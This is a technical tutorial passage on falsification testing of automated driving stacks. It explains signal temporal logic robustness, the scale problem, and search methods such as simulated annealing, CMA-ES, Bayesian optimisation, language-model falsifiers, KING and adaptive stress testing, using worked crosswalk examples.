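Many safety requirements are more complicated than "do not hit the pedestrian". Testers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, and words such as "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" build longer statements from these comparisons. Robustness is the margin by which a run satisfies such a statement. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that robustness has several definitions, and that the one using minima and maxima is the most common in testing.

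For a basic statement, the robustness $\rho$ is the difference between the quantity and its limit. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the rules for basic statements, "not", "and" and "or", and *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adds those for "always" and "eventually":

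$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(q \geq \epsilon,\, t) &= q(t) - \epsilon \\
\rho(\text{not } \varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2,\, t) &= \min\left(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\right) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2,\, t) &= \max\left(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\right) \\
\rho(\text{always } \varphi) &= \min_t \rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) &= \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)
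\end{aligned}
$$

The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' margins, because both parts have to hold and the one with the smaller margin would fail first. "Always" is an "and" over every time step, so it also takes the minimum. An "or" needs only one part to hold, so its robustness is the larger margin, and "eventually" is an "or" over every time step. Miss distance is the robustness of "always, the gap is greater than zero".

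Corso and colleagues use "eventually" to write the requirement that a vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal during the next 100 seconds. The requirement's robustness is the largest value of $10 - d_{\text{goal}}(t)$ in that period, where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the goal in feet. A vehicle whose closest approach is 25 feet scores $-15$, regardless of its distance at other times.

The pedestrian requirement used by Sorokin and colleagues, under which the car must not come within one metre while still moving, needs an "or" inside an "always". If we count the car as stationary below 0.1 metres per second, the requirement becomes "always, the gap is more than 1 metre or the speed is below 0.1 metres per second". With gap $g$ and speed $v$, its robustness is

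$$\rho = \min_t \max\left(g(t) - 1,\; 0.1 - v(t)\right)$$

The fast run passes with a robustness of 1.0, since its gap never drops below 2 metres. The slow run fails with a robustness of $-0.38$, set at its worst moment, when the gap is 0.62 metres and the car is still moving at 0.48 metres per second. The choice of requirement can therefore change whether a run passes as well as how the two runs rank.

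A robustness of exactly zero doesn't show whether a requirement was met, because "the gap is greater than zero" and "the gap is at least zero" have the same robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* treats zero as inconclusive, while *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* counts it as satisfied. Two programs that agree on every other run can disagree on a run with zero robustness, so a tester should state which convention applies.

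*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows that robustness is Lipschitz continuous in the trajectory, meaning that a change in the trajectory changes robustness by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. This bound does not extend to changes in the disturbance, because a pedestrian who steps out slightly later may cause the driving stack to make a different decision, which can abruptly change the whole trajectory.

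### Minimum, final value and average

Most of these measures produce one value per time step, and the program has to combine those values into one. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists the minimum, maximum, mean, quantiles and sum as popular choices, and concludes that it is not yet possible to say which is best in general. For a requirement that something must never happen, however, the sign condition calls for the minimum over the run, because a single bad moment is enough for a failure and the minimum always reflects it.

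The gap at the end of the run may not have the right sign. If a car clears the pedestrian by ten centimetres and drives on at 11.17 metres per second, it is about 56 metres away five seconds later. The final gap then reflects how long the simulation ran after the near miss. If the simulation stops at a collision, the final gap has the right sign, which is one reason adaptive stress testing can use it, but it still ranks safe runs poorly by how close they came to failure.

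Another option is to measure how long the danger lasted. Time exposed time to collision is the total time during which the time to collision is at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of one second, the fast run scores about 1.1 seconds and the slow run scores zero. But every other run that stays above the limit also scores zero, including one in which the pedestrian never leaves the kerb.

SafePlanner uses averages. Its score for a run is

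$$\text{score} = \omega_0\, \overline{d}_{\text{obs}} + \omega_1\, \overline{d}_{\text{lat}} + \omega_2\, \overline{\theta}$$

Here $\overline{d}_{\text{obs}}$ is the average gap to the other vehicle, $\overline{d}_{\text{lat}}$ is the average distance from the centre of the target lane, and $\overline{\theta}$ is the average angle between the car's heading and the lane. Kim and colleagues chose the weights $\omega_0$, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ by experiment. They reason that an accident is more likely when vehicles are close together, though they acknowledge the relationship may not be linear.

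The average gap between a car and pedestrians is a poor measure of distance to failure because it can make a collision look far safer than correct behaviour. A car that approaches a pedestrian from 100 metres away at constant speed and hits them has an average gap of 50 metres. A car that correctly waits three metres from a crosswalk for ten seconds while people cross has an average gap of about three metres.

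Kim and colleagues used the score only to select which scenarios to vary next. They identified failed runs with separate checks for collisions, cars that stopped moving and cars that failed to complete their mission. The score has no term for standing still or missing a destination. Of the 520 hazardous behaviours they found, at least 407 were in categories that involved no collision.

SafePlanner still found more bugs when the score guided its search. In nine hours, a version without the guided search found 30% fewer distinct bugs, and fully random testing found 60% fewer. No version used the smallest gap instead of the average, so the experiment does not show whether averaging helped or hurt.

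A weighted sum can hide a failure even when each part is a sound measure, because a large margin on one requirement can offset a violation of another. Suppose a car must avoid a pedestrian and stay in its lane, and it hits the pedestrian while driving 0.8 metres clear of the lane marking. The gap to the pedestrian is zero and the lane margin is 0.8 metres, so their weighted sum is positive for any positive weights. The minimum of the two is zero, which correctly indicates the collision.

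### The scale problem

The minimum gives the right sign, but it hides every margin except the smallest. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Their example is the requirement that a car must be travelling faster than 20 kilometres per hour whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. In robustness terms, this is

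$$\min_t \max\left(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\; \text{speed}(t) - 20\right)$$

The first term can be in the thousands, while the second is in the tens, so the search gets no information about the speed whenever the engine is well below its limit. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the first term sixty times larger and the problem worse.

The same thing happens at the crosswalk if we add a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour to the requirement that the car does not hit the pedestrian. The robustness of a run is now the smaller of two margins, the miss distance and the smallest amount by which the car stayed below the limit. A car approaching at 11.17 metres per second has a speed margin of 2.7 metres per second, or 9.8 kilometres per hour. Suppose it stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian in one run and 8 metres short in another. With speed in metres per second, both runs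 score 2.7, so the scores don't show which came closer to a collision. With speed in kilometres per hour, the runs score 5 and 8.

A change of units multiplies a margin by a positive constant, so it can change the guidance a search receives but never the margin's sign or the verdict on a run. Even when all margins use the same unit, one can keep another from affecting the result. Corso and colleagues give the requirement that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart at nearly the same height, the horizontal margin is 2,500 feet, and the vertical margin has no effect on the result.

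Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of signal scale on Breach, an established falsification tool, using a simulated automatic transmission. One requirement was that the car's speed and its engine speed both stay below a limit. The researchers multiplied the car's speed signal by different factors, which left the car's behaviour unchanged, and ran 30 searches for each factor. Breach found a failure in all 30 searches with a factor of 0.01, in 15 at the original scale, and in none with factors of 10 or 1,000. The small factor probably made the car's speed the smallest margin, so the search reduced that margin until it found a failure, while the large factors made the engine speed the smallest margin instead.

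### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is normalisation, which divides each margin by the range of values it can take. Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know these ranges in advance. The choice of range also affects the comparison just as the choice of units does. Suppose the speed margin is 9.8 kilometres per hour. If we divide it by the 50 kilometres per hour limit and divide the gap by 50 metres, the gap becomes the smaller margin once it falls below 9.8 metres. If we divide the gap by 100 metres instead, the threshold becomes 19.6 metres. Normalisation makes the comparison between requirements explicit, but someone still has to choose the ranges, and taking the minimum still discards the larger margin.

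Smooth approximations replace the minimum with a function that depends on every margin. A common one, for margins $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_n$, is

$$\widetilde{\min}(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_n) = -\frac{1}{k} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k\rho_i}$$

The constant $k$ controls how closely the smooth minimum follows the true minimum. With $k = 1$ and speed in metres per second, the runs that stopped 5 and 8 metres short now score 2.62 and 2.71, so the search can distinguish them. But the sign of the score can be wrong. A safe run with two margins of 0.5 scores $-0.19$, which is a false failure. Raising $k$ to 10 corrects this score to 0.43, but makes the runs that stopped 5 and 8 metres short almost indistinguishable again. A tester can avoid false failures by using the smooth minimum to guide the search and the exact minimum for the verdict. Smoothness also helps gradient-based methods, but a black-box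 tester cannot use them.

Corso and colleagues also describe a method that minimises $-e^{-\rho}$ instead of the robustness $\rho$. This transformation compresses large margins and moves the boundary between safe and failed runs from 0 to $-1$. Since it preserves the order of the runs, it cannot recover a margin that was already lost when the minimum was taken.

The third remedy treats each requirement separately. Zhang and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which takes its name from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each step of the search, the algorithm chooses one of the two parts of the requirement and tries to reduce only that part's robustness. It prefers the part on which it has made more progress so far, measured as

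$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{largest robustness so far} - \text{latest robustness}}{\text{largest robustness so far}}$$

but it occasionally tries the other as well. The reward is a ratio, so units cancel out. Reducing a gap from 40 metres to 10 earns 0.75, and so does reducing it from 4,000 centimetres to 1,000.

This method found failures in 27 to 29 of 30 searches at every scale on the transmission requirement where Breach had been unsuccessful. It also succeeded more often than Breach on most of the requirements the researchers had not rescaled. However, the tests used small models of components, such as a transmission and a fuel controller, rather than complete driving stacks.

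The bandit method covers only requirements of the form "always, A and B" or "always, A or B". The second form is harder, because violating A alone is not a failure. When the search works on A, it counts only the moments at which B is already violated, and if there are none, it has no guidance. The method also splits the available runs between the two parts, and the search on each part learns only from the runs assigned to it. The tester can still receive a single number per run, but must be able to choose which part of the requirement that number measures.

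Some testers record several scores for each run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a test's result as a list of scores and uses a separate rule to turn the list into a pass or a fail. This keeps one score from hiding another and lets the verdict follow the requirement exactly. But runs cannot always be ranked by a list of scores. If the scores are miss distance and time to collision, neither the slow run nor the fast run at the crosswalk is worse on both, so the search has to keep exploring around each. Norden and colleagues regard the bias from a single measure as a limitation of their approach and suggest using several, but they warn that each additional measure reveals more about how the tested system drives.

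## How a search uses one number per run

A search that receives one number per run chooses a complete scenario, runs it in the simulator, and reads the distance to failure. It then uses the distances so far to choose the next scenario. A falsification search stops at the first distance of zero or below, or when its budget runs out.

A search for the most likely failure has to continue after the first failure, and the distance gives it no reason to prefer one failure to another. Corso and colleagues describe a score that changes at the boundary. If $d(x)$ is the distance to failure in scenario $x$ and $p(x)$ is the scenario's probability density, the score is

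$$c(x) = \begin{cases} d(x) & \text{if the run was safe} \\ -p(x) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

Safe runs have positive scores and failures have negative ones. A search that minimises this score first moves towards a failure, then towards more likely failures.

### Random search at the crosswalk

Suppose that in the crosswalk example, unknown to the tester, the driving stack's perception module never recognises the pedestrian, so the car drives on at 11.17 metres per second. Its front bumper reaches the pedestrian's line 6.0 seconds into the run, and its rear leaves the line at 6.4 seconds. The pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the car's lane. With the car and pedestrian sizes used earlier, the pedestrian enters the car's path after walking 2.85 metres and leaves it after 5.15 metres.

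The simulator returns the smallest sideways gap between the two while the car crosses the pedestrian's line. For a pedestrian who steps out at time $\tau$ and walks at speed $v$, this is

$$d(\tau, v) = \begin{cases} 2.85 - v\,(6.4 - \tau) & \text{if the car passes first} \\ v\,(6.0 - \tau) - 5.15 & \text{if the pedestrian clears the path first} \\ 0 & \text{if they collide} \end{cases}$$

A pedestrian who steps out after 6.4 seconds is still on the kerb when the car passes, so the distance is 2.85 metres.

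Random search draws $\tau$ and $v$ without regard to earlier results. Suppose it draws $\tau$ between 0 and 10 seconds and $v$ between 0.5 and 2.5 metres per second, and its first four runs are these:

| Run | $\tau$ (s) | $v$ (m/s) | What happens | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | Pedestrian clears the path first | 4.85 |
| B | 8.0 | 1.2 | Car passes before the pedestrian steps out | 2.85 |
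| C | 5.5 | 0.8 | Car passes first | 2.13 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.7 | Pedestrian clears the path first | 0.97 |

Random search uses only the sign of the distance, which shows whether a run failed, so the size of the distance doesn't affect what it tries next. Run D missed a collision by less than a metre, but this doesn't make the search more likely to try a similar pedestrian.

About 19% of the pedestrians in these ranges are hit, so random search needs about five runs on average to find a collision. A better stack would fail in a much smaller region, so the guidance described below would help more.

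### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps one current scenario and proposes a random change to it. If the current distance is $d$ and the new run is safe with distance $d'$, the search moves to the new scenario with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta (d' - d)}\right)$$

The search always accepts a smaller distance and sometimes accepts a larger one. If it never accepted a larger one, it would get stuck wherever every small change increased the distance. The constant $\beta$ controls how strictly the search rejects larger distances, and testers usually raise it as the search goes on.

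A search that starts from run A with $\beta = 1$ might go like this:

| Run | $\tau$ (s) | $v$ (m/s) | Distance (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.85 | Starting point |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.41 | Moves here |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.40 | Stays at run 2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.31 | Moves here |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0 | Collision |

In run 5, the pedestrian was 19 centimetres short of clearing the path when the car arrived. Run 3 increased the distance by 0.99 metres, so the search had a 37% chance of moving there, but in this example it stayed where it was.

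The acceptance rule depends on the size of the distances. If the search uses their logarithms instead, the probability of accepting run 3 rises to $2.41/3.40$, or 71%. Near a failure, logarithms lower the probability. A move from 10 centimetres to 60 has a 61% chance of being accepted with the original distances but a 17% chance with their logarithms, so the search is much less likely to leave a near miss. The probability also depends on the units. If the simulator reported centimetres and $\beta$ stayed at 1, the chance of accepting run 3 would be $e^{-99}$, and the search would in practice accept only improvements.

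The proposed changes must also stay within the permitted ranges. Corso and colleagues describe a method called hit and run, which picks a random direction, calculates how far it can move that way before breaking a limit, and then picks a point within that distance.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of scenarios. It runs them all, selects some with small distances to failure as parents, combines pairs of parents into new scenarios, and makes small random changes to some of these. The new scenarios replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

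Suppose the four random runs are the population, and the algorithm selects C and D as parents. The simplest way to combine them is to swap one of their two numbers. One child takes its start time from D and its walking speed from C, which gives $\tau = 2.4$ and $v = 0.8$. This pedestrian has walked 2.88 metres when the bumper arrives, so the car hits them. Parent D walked too fast to be hit and parent C started too late, but this child does neither. The other child, with $\tau = 5.5$ and $v = 1.7$, is safe with a distance of 1.32 metres.

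A genetic algorithm can use the size of the distances or only their order, depending on how it selects parents. In tournament selection, it draws two scenarios at random and keeps the one with the smaller distance. Run D wins whenever it is drawn, which is half the time. Only the order matters, so replacing the distances with their logarithms doesn't change the selection. Another rule selects each scenario with a probability proportional to the inverse of its distance. This also gives run D a 50% chance, but using the logarithms of the distances in centimetres lowers it to 29%.

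The tester can also lose the order of the runs by rounding the score. In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) scored each run's risk out of 22, with ten points for a collision and up to four for each of three other measures, including the smallest distance between the vehicles. They awarded the points in bands, so two near misses in the same bands receive the same score even if one was closer. For each of six intersection situations in CARLA, they ran a genetic algorithm for 30 generations of 100 scenarios, then compared it with 3,000 random scenarios. The 36,000 runs took about 135 hours. They report that the genetic algorithm produced significantly more high-risk situations than random sampling.

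### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, keeps a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a population. It draws each candidate from a normal distribution with mean $m$, overall step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, which describes the shape of the cloud of candidates. After running the candidates, it ranks them by distance and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best $\mu$:

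$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{(i)}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the candidate with the $i$-th smallest distance, and the weights $w_i$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. The algorithm then stretches the cloud in the directions that led to good candidates. In simplified form, with a learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\, C + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, \frac{(x_{(i)} - m)(x_{(i)} - m)^\top}{\sigma^2}$$

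The full algorithm also adjusts $\sigma$, making it larger when successive steps go the same way and smaller when they cancel out.

Suppose the mean is at $\tau = 2.0$ and $v = 2.0$, where the distance is 2.85 metres, and the algorithm draws four candidates. The pairs $(1.4, 2.3)$ and $(2.6, 2.2)$ have distances of 5.43 and 2.33 metres, while $(2.5, 1.7)$ and $(2.3, 1.6)$ have distances of 0.80 and 0.77 metres. With equal weights on the best two, the new mean is $(2.4, 1.65)$. In both of these, the pedestrian steps out later and walks more slowly than at the old mean, so the algorithm stretches its sampling distribution in that direction. The next generation is more likely to include a pedestrian such as $(2.9, 1.5)$, whom the car hits.

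CMA-ES uses only the order of the distances. Given the same random numbers, it would draw exactly the same candidates if the distances were replaced by their logarithms or transformed in any other way that preserves their order. For example, minimising $-e^{-\rho}$ instead of the robustness $\rho$ would not affect CMA-ES, though it can change the course of simulated annealing or Bayesian optimisation.

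### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the distances to build a statistical model of the whole map, called a surrogate. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts a distance $\mu(x)$ for every scenario that has not yet run, with a standard deviation $s(x)$ that grows with the scenario's separation from earlier runs. The search then looks for the scenario that minimises, for example,

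$$\mu(x) - \kappa\, s(x)$$

and runs it. The constant $\kappa$ determines how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 near run D, and 2.5 metres with a standard deviation of 1.2 in a region without any runs. With $\kappa = 2$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the search explores the empty region. With $\kappa = 1$, they are 0.7 and 1.3, so it stays near run D.

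The surrogate uses the size of every distance. Halfway between runs A and D, at $\tau = 1.7$ and $v = 1.85$, a model that averages the two distances predicts 2.91 metres, while one that averages their logarithms predicts 2.17 metres. The true value is 2.8 metres, so the original distances work better here. Logarithms can work better when most distances are large and the differences between near misses would otherwise be lost.

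Corso and colleagues recommend surrogates for computationally demanding or noisy simulations, because choosing the next scenario takes little computation compared with a run. *D4+* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation in this way to find dangerous manoeuvres in CARLA. However, Gaussian-process surrogates scale poorly to many variables and many runs. One remedy in the survey is to keep a coarse model of the whole space and build separate, finer models of promising regions.

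### The cost of long scenarios

The crosswalk search has been easy so far because it chooses only two numbers. In the crosswalk experiments of Koren and colleagues, the search chose six disturbance values at each of 100 steps, for a total of 600. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the same six values per pedestrian.

Trying ten values of each number takes 100 runs for the two-parameter map and $10^{600}$ for the longer scenario. Even with two values per number, the longer scenario has about $4 \times 10^{180}$ combinations. Guided methods do not need to try them all, but they have to estimate more as the number of parameters grows. The covariance matrix of CMA-ES has three distinct entries for two parameters and 180,300 for 600. At 30 seconds per run, a three-hour search in CARLA is limited to about 360 runs.

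Testers usually deal with this by choosing fewer numbers. For example, they set the pedestrian's speed at five moments and interpolate between them, rather than setting it at every step. The search then has five numbers to choose, however long the scenario lasts. But it can no longer find a failure that depends on something brief, such as a single step of sensor noise. Corso and colleagues describe a method that also searches over how finely to divide time, so the tester doesn't have to decide that in advance. Reinforcement learning and tree search build the scenario step by step instead of choosing the whole sequence at once.

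### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

A search can also fit more runs into limited computing time by using a simplified simulator for some of them. Sorokin and colleagues built SimFusion, which chooses between a detailed and a simplified simulator for each scenario. It first runs a set of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, it uses the simplified simulator when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.

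The search is a genetic algorithm with tournament selection. It uses two numbers per run rather than one, because every scenario has two objectives, such as the distance to other vehicles and the distance to the goal.

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches that used only one of the simulators. They also tested a surrogate that predicts the distances themselves and skips the detailed simulation when the prediction is clear enough. They ran each method six times per scenario and confirmed failures in the detailed simulator. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search.

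| Scenario | Time budget | Simplified only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 h | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 2.5 h | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 h | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The search budgets don't include training, which required 7.4 hours of data collection for Autoware Mini. Spreading that time over six searches raises SimFusion's time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with about 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone in the pedestrian scenario. With only one three-hour search, SimFusion's time per failure would rise to about 152 seconds, and it would lose its advantage.

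Most of the gains seem to come from mixing the simulators, though the experiment does not identify why mixing helps. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to the classifier, because SimFusion found 17% more failures with Autoware Mini, and 22% more in the lane-change scenario, than a version that picked the simulator at random. But those margins are small next to the overall gains, and the 22% margin implies that random choice found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Extra runs do not explain the gains either, since SimFusion made fewer runs than the detailed-only search in the cutting-in scenario (305 against 320).

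The classifier also predicts only whether the two simulators agree on pass or fail, while the genetic algorithm compares distances. If the simplified simulator gives 2 metres where the detailed one would give 5, both runs pass, but the search may keep the wrong scenario. The search also misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the runs that had passed in the simplified simulator, 20% of those in the pedestrian scenario failed in the detailed simulator.

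### Language models as falsifiers

The methods above treat $\tau$ and $v$ as two unlabelled numbers. A language model can also use their names, so it may infer without any distance data that a pedestrian who steps out just before the car arrives is in danger.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tests this idea on 21 requirements from a yearly competition for falsification tools. At each step, a program shows a language model the ten most recent inputs and their robustness values, and the model proposes one new input. No fixed rule determines whether the model responds to the order of those values or to their size.

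With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. The ranking was based first on how many of ten searches succeeded, then on the average number of simulations. The language model had at most 100 simulations per search, while the competing tools had 1,500. However, none of the benchmarks is a complete driving stack. They include an automatic transmission, a simple model of cars chasing one another, an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system and a steam condenser.

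On six requirements, the model found a failure with its first simulation in all ten searches. One of these requirements was that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, which full throttle without braking violates. The model has no earlier distances to use when it makes its first proposal, so these successes come entirely from the description of the problem.

A separate experiment with the smaller gpt-5-nano shows how much the description contributes. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and their robustness, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed requirement, and one of ten searches failed. With the signal names and the text of the requirement, it needed 1.4 simulations on average, and no search failed. But on one of the car-chasing requirements, all ten searches succeeded with the numbers-only prompt and only seven with the fullest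 prompt.

The method did badly where the names revealed little. On one requirement for a neural network controller, gpt-5-mini succeeded in one of ten searches, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 on average. gpt-5-mini also never broke two requirements about gear changes, where the robustness stays at the same value over large regions. The models tested were small ones from 2025, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the larger of their two OpenAI models generally did better, so newer models may narrow these gaps. The method was also slow, with each gpt-5-mini step taking about 82 seconds on the transmission benchmark, nearly three times as long as one of the CARLA runs above.

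*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to create driving scenarios in CARLA. One writes the scenarios, and a stronger one gives it new advice when the collision rate and time to collision stop improving. To keep the search space small, the method divides the area around the car into nine regions and describes each vehicle by a sequence of regions and speeds. On average, 91% of its scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic algorithm that used the same regions. The genetic algorithm produced more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), though its results varied more. The language models receive more than one number per run, so this comparison does not show that they make better use of the distance.

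### The price of having no gradients

All these methods have to discover by trial which changes reduce the distance. A gradient gives this information directly. In run A at the crosswalk, the distance is $v(6.0 - \tau) - 5.15$, so its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial v} = 6.0 - \tau = 5.0, \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial \tau} = -v = -2.0$$

Walking 0.1 metres per second more slowly reduces the distance by 50 centimetres, and stepping out 0.1 seconds later reduces it by 20 centimetres. A black-box tester can estimate both derivatives with two more runs, changing one number in each. With 600 numbers, finding the direction of a single step takes 600 more runs, or five hours at 30 seconds each.

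*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) measured how much gradients help in practice. Its method, also called KING, changes the steering and acceleration of other vehicles to make them collide with the car under test. It uses a simple model of vehicle motion to calculate how each change would move those vehicles and so alter their gap to the car. The calculation ignores that the car might react differently. KING therefore needs no access to the inside of the driving stack, but it needs the positions of all vehicles at every step, so a tester who receives only one number per run could not use it.

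The experiment covered 80 routes, each with one, two or four other vehicles. A scenario had 80 time steps with two values per vehicle, so the search had to choose 160, 320 or 640 numbers. Every method had 180 seconds of computing time per scenario. A search succeeded if it caused a collision while the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit each other. The table shows the number of successes out of 80.

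| Method | 160 numbers | 320 numbers | 640 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 69 | 66 | 63 |
| CMA-ES | 54 | 60 | 50 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 51 | 55 | 51 |
| Random search | 50 | 55 | 55 |

Overall, KING succeeded in 82.5% of cases and CMA-ES, the best black-box method, in 68.3%. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 14 percentage points as a 20% (relative) improvement. KING made fewer attempts than CMA-ES because each of its iterations took 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.4 for CMA-ES.

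The black-box methods did little better than random search, and with 640 numbers both did slightly worse, though differences of four or five scenarios could be due to chance. CMA-ES had time for only about 130 iterations per scenario, which is very few for learning about hundreds of numbers. A longer budget might have helped it more than it would have helped random search. A method that estimated gradients from extra runs, instead of calculating them, succeeded in only 30% of cases.

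Gradients made almost no difference to the time needed to reach a 50% success rate. KING took 7.8 seconds on average, and CMA-ES took 8.2. The difference was larger on the harder scenarios.

Hanselmann and colleagues tested a version that also calculated gradients through the driving stack and its simulated input. It succeeded in 75.8% of cases, fewer than KING, because each iteration took 3.3 seconds. They suspect these gradients would matter more for a stack that is harder to defeat. KING's approximation is less accurate when the car often brakes or swerves in response.

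Later work has made gradients easier to obtain. *ReGentS* (2024) replaces KING's approximate gradients with exact ones from Waymax, a fully differentiable simulator, and compares the results with KING's. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) tested search with and without gradients on a different problem, choosing the car's own actions. Combining the two approaches worked best, because trying many actions found good ones by chance and gradients then refined them.

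Other recent methods work without gradients from the tested system by using a learned model to generate scenarios. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) treats the planner under test as a black box and steers a generative model of another vehicle's movements towards dangerous behaviour. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trains a generator of starting positions using only a danger score from each completed run. Such a generator takes many runs to train, but can then produce new scenarios without a new search each time.

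## Building a scenario step by step, with and without the distance

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by choosing the disturbances of a scenario one time step at a time. In the longer crosswalk scenario, it picks six numbers, runs the simulator for one step and picks the next six, instead of fixing all 600 before the run starts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used the method to find likely near-collisions between aircraft that relied on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. The work on cars described below dates mostly from 2018 to 2021 and tested simple driver models, not complete driving stacks.

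### The interface and the reward

The search needs three functions from the simulator. The first resets the simulation to its starting state. The second applies one disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration for the next tenth of a second, lets the car respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The third reports whether the run is over, because of a failure or because time has run out.

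This turns the search into a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which each action leads to a new state and earns a reward. The disturbances are the actions, and the car under test is part of the environment. Reinforcement learning can then use trial and error to find the actions with the highest total reward.

A black-box search has no access to the simulation's state $s_t$, so it represents the state by the list of past disturbances $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ and returns to it by replaying the list. Replaying works only if the simulator is repeatable, as with the lists of random seeds described earlier.

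Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the general form of the reward. Without its optional extra term for each step, it is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta\, d(s_T) & \text{if it has ended without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{if it is still going} \end{cases}$$

Here $d(s_T)$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The total for a failing run is the sum of its log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure has the highest total. The penalty $\alpha$ must be large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores higher than any safe run.

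If $p$ does not depend on the state, the search can calculate the probabilities itself. It then needs little more from the simulator than one number at the end of each run.

### How likely behaviour leads away from failures

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the rewards for likely disturbances give no information about how to cause a failure. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events, so these rewards can lead the search away from failures.

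Suppose that a pedestrian who walks straight ends the run two metres from the car. Each sidestep towards the car brings the pedestrian 20 centimetres closer and lowers the log-probability by 3, and ten sidesteps cause a collision. With $\alpha = 100{,}000$, and counting the log-probability of walking straight as zero, the totals are as follows:

| Sidesteps | Final distance | Total without distance ($\beta = 0$) | Total with distance ($\beta = 10{,}000$) |
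|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | −100,000 | −120,000 |
| 5 | 1.0 m | −100,015 | −110,015 |
| 9 | 0.2 m | −100,027 | −102,027 |
| 10 | Collision | −30 | −30 |

Without the distance, every sidestep short of the tenth lowers the total, so a search that learns from these runs will make the pedestrian walk straight. It finds the collision only if it happens to try all ten sidesteps. With the distance, each sidestep subtracts 3 from the total but adds 2,000, so the search keeps improving until it reaches the collision.

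The final distance works in this example because the run ends while the pedestrian is still near the car. If the car narrowly misses the pedestrian and then drives on, the final distance does not reflect the near miss.

### When a distance term leaves the best scenario unchanged

The final-distance term cannot change which scenario is best if a failure exists and $\alpha$ is large enough. It lowers only the totals of safe runs, so the most likely failure still has the highest total.

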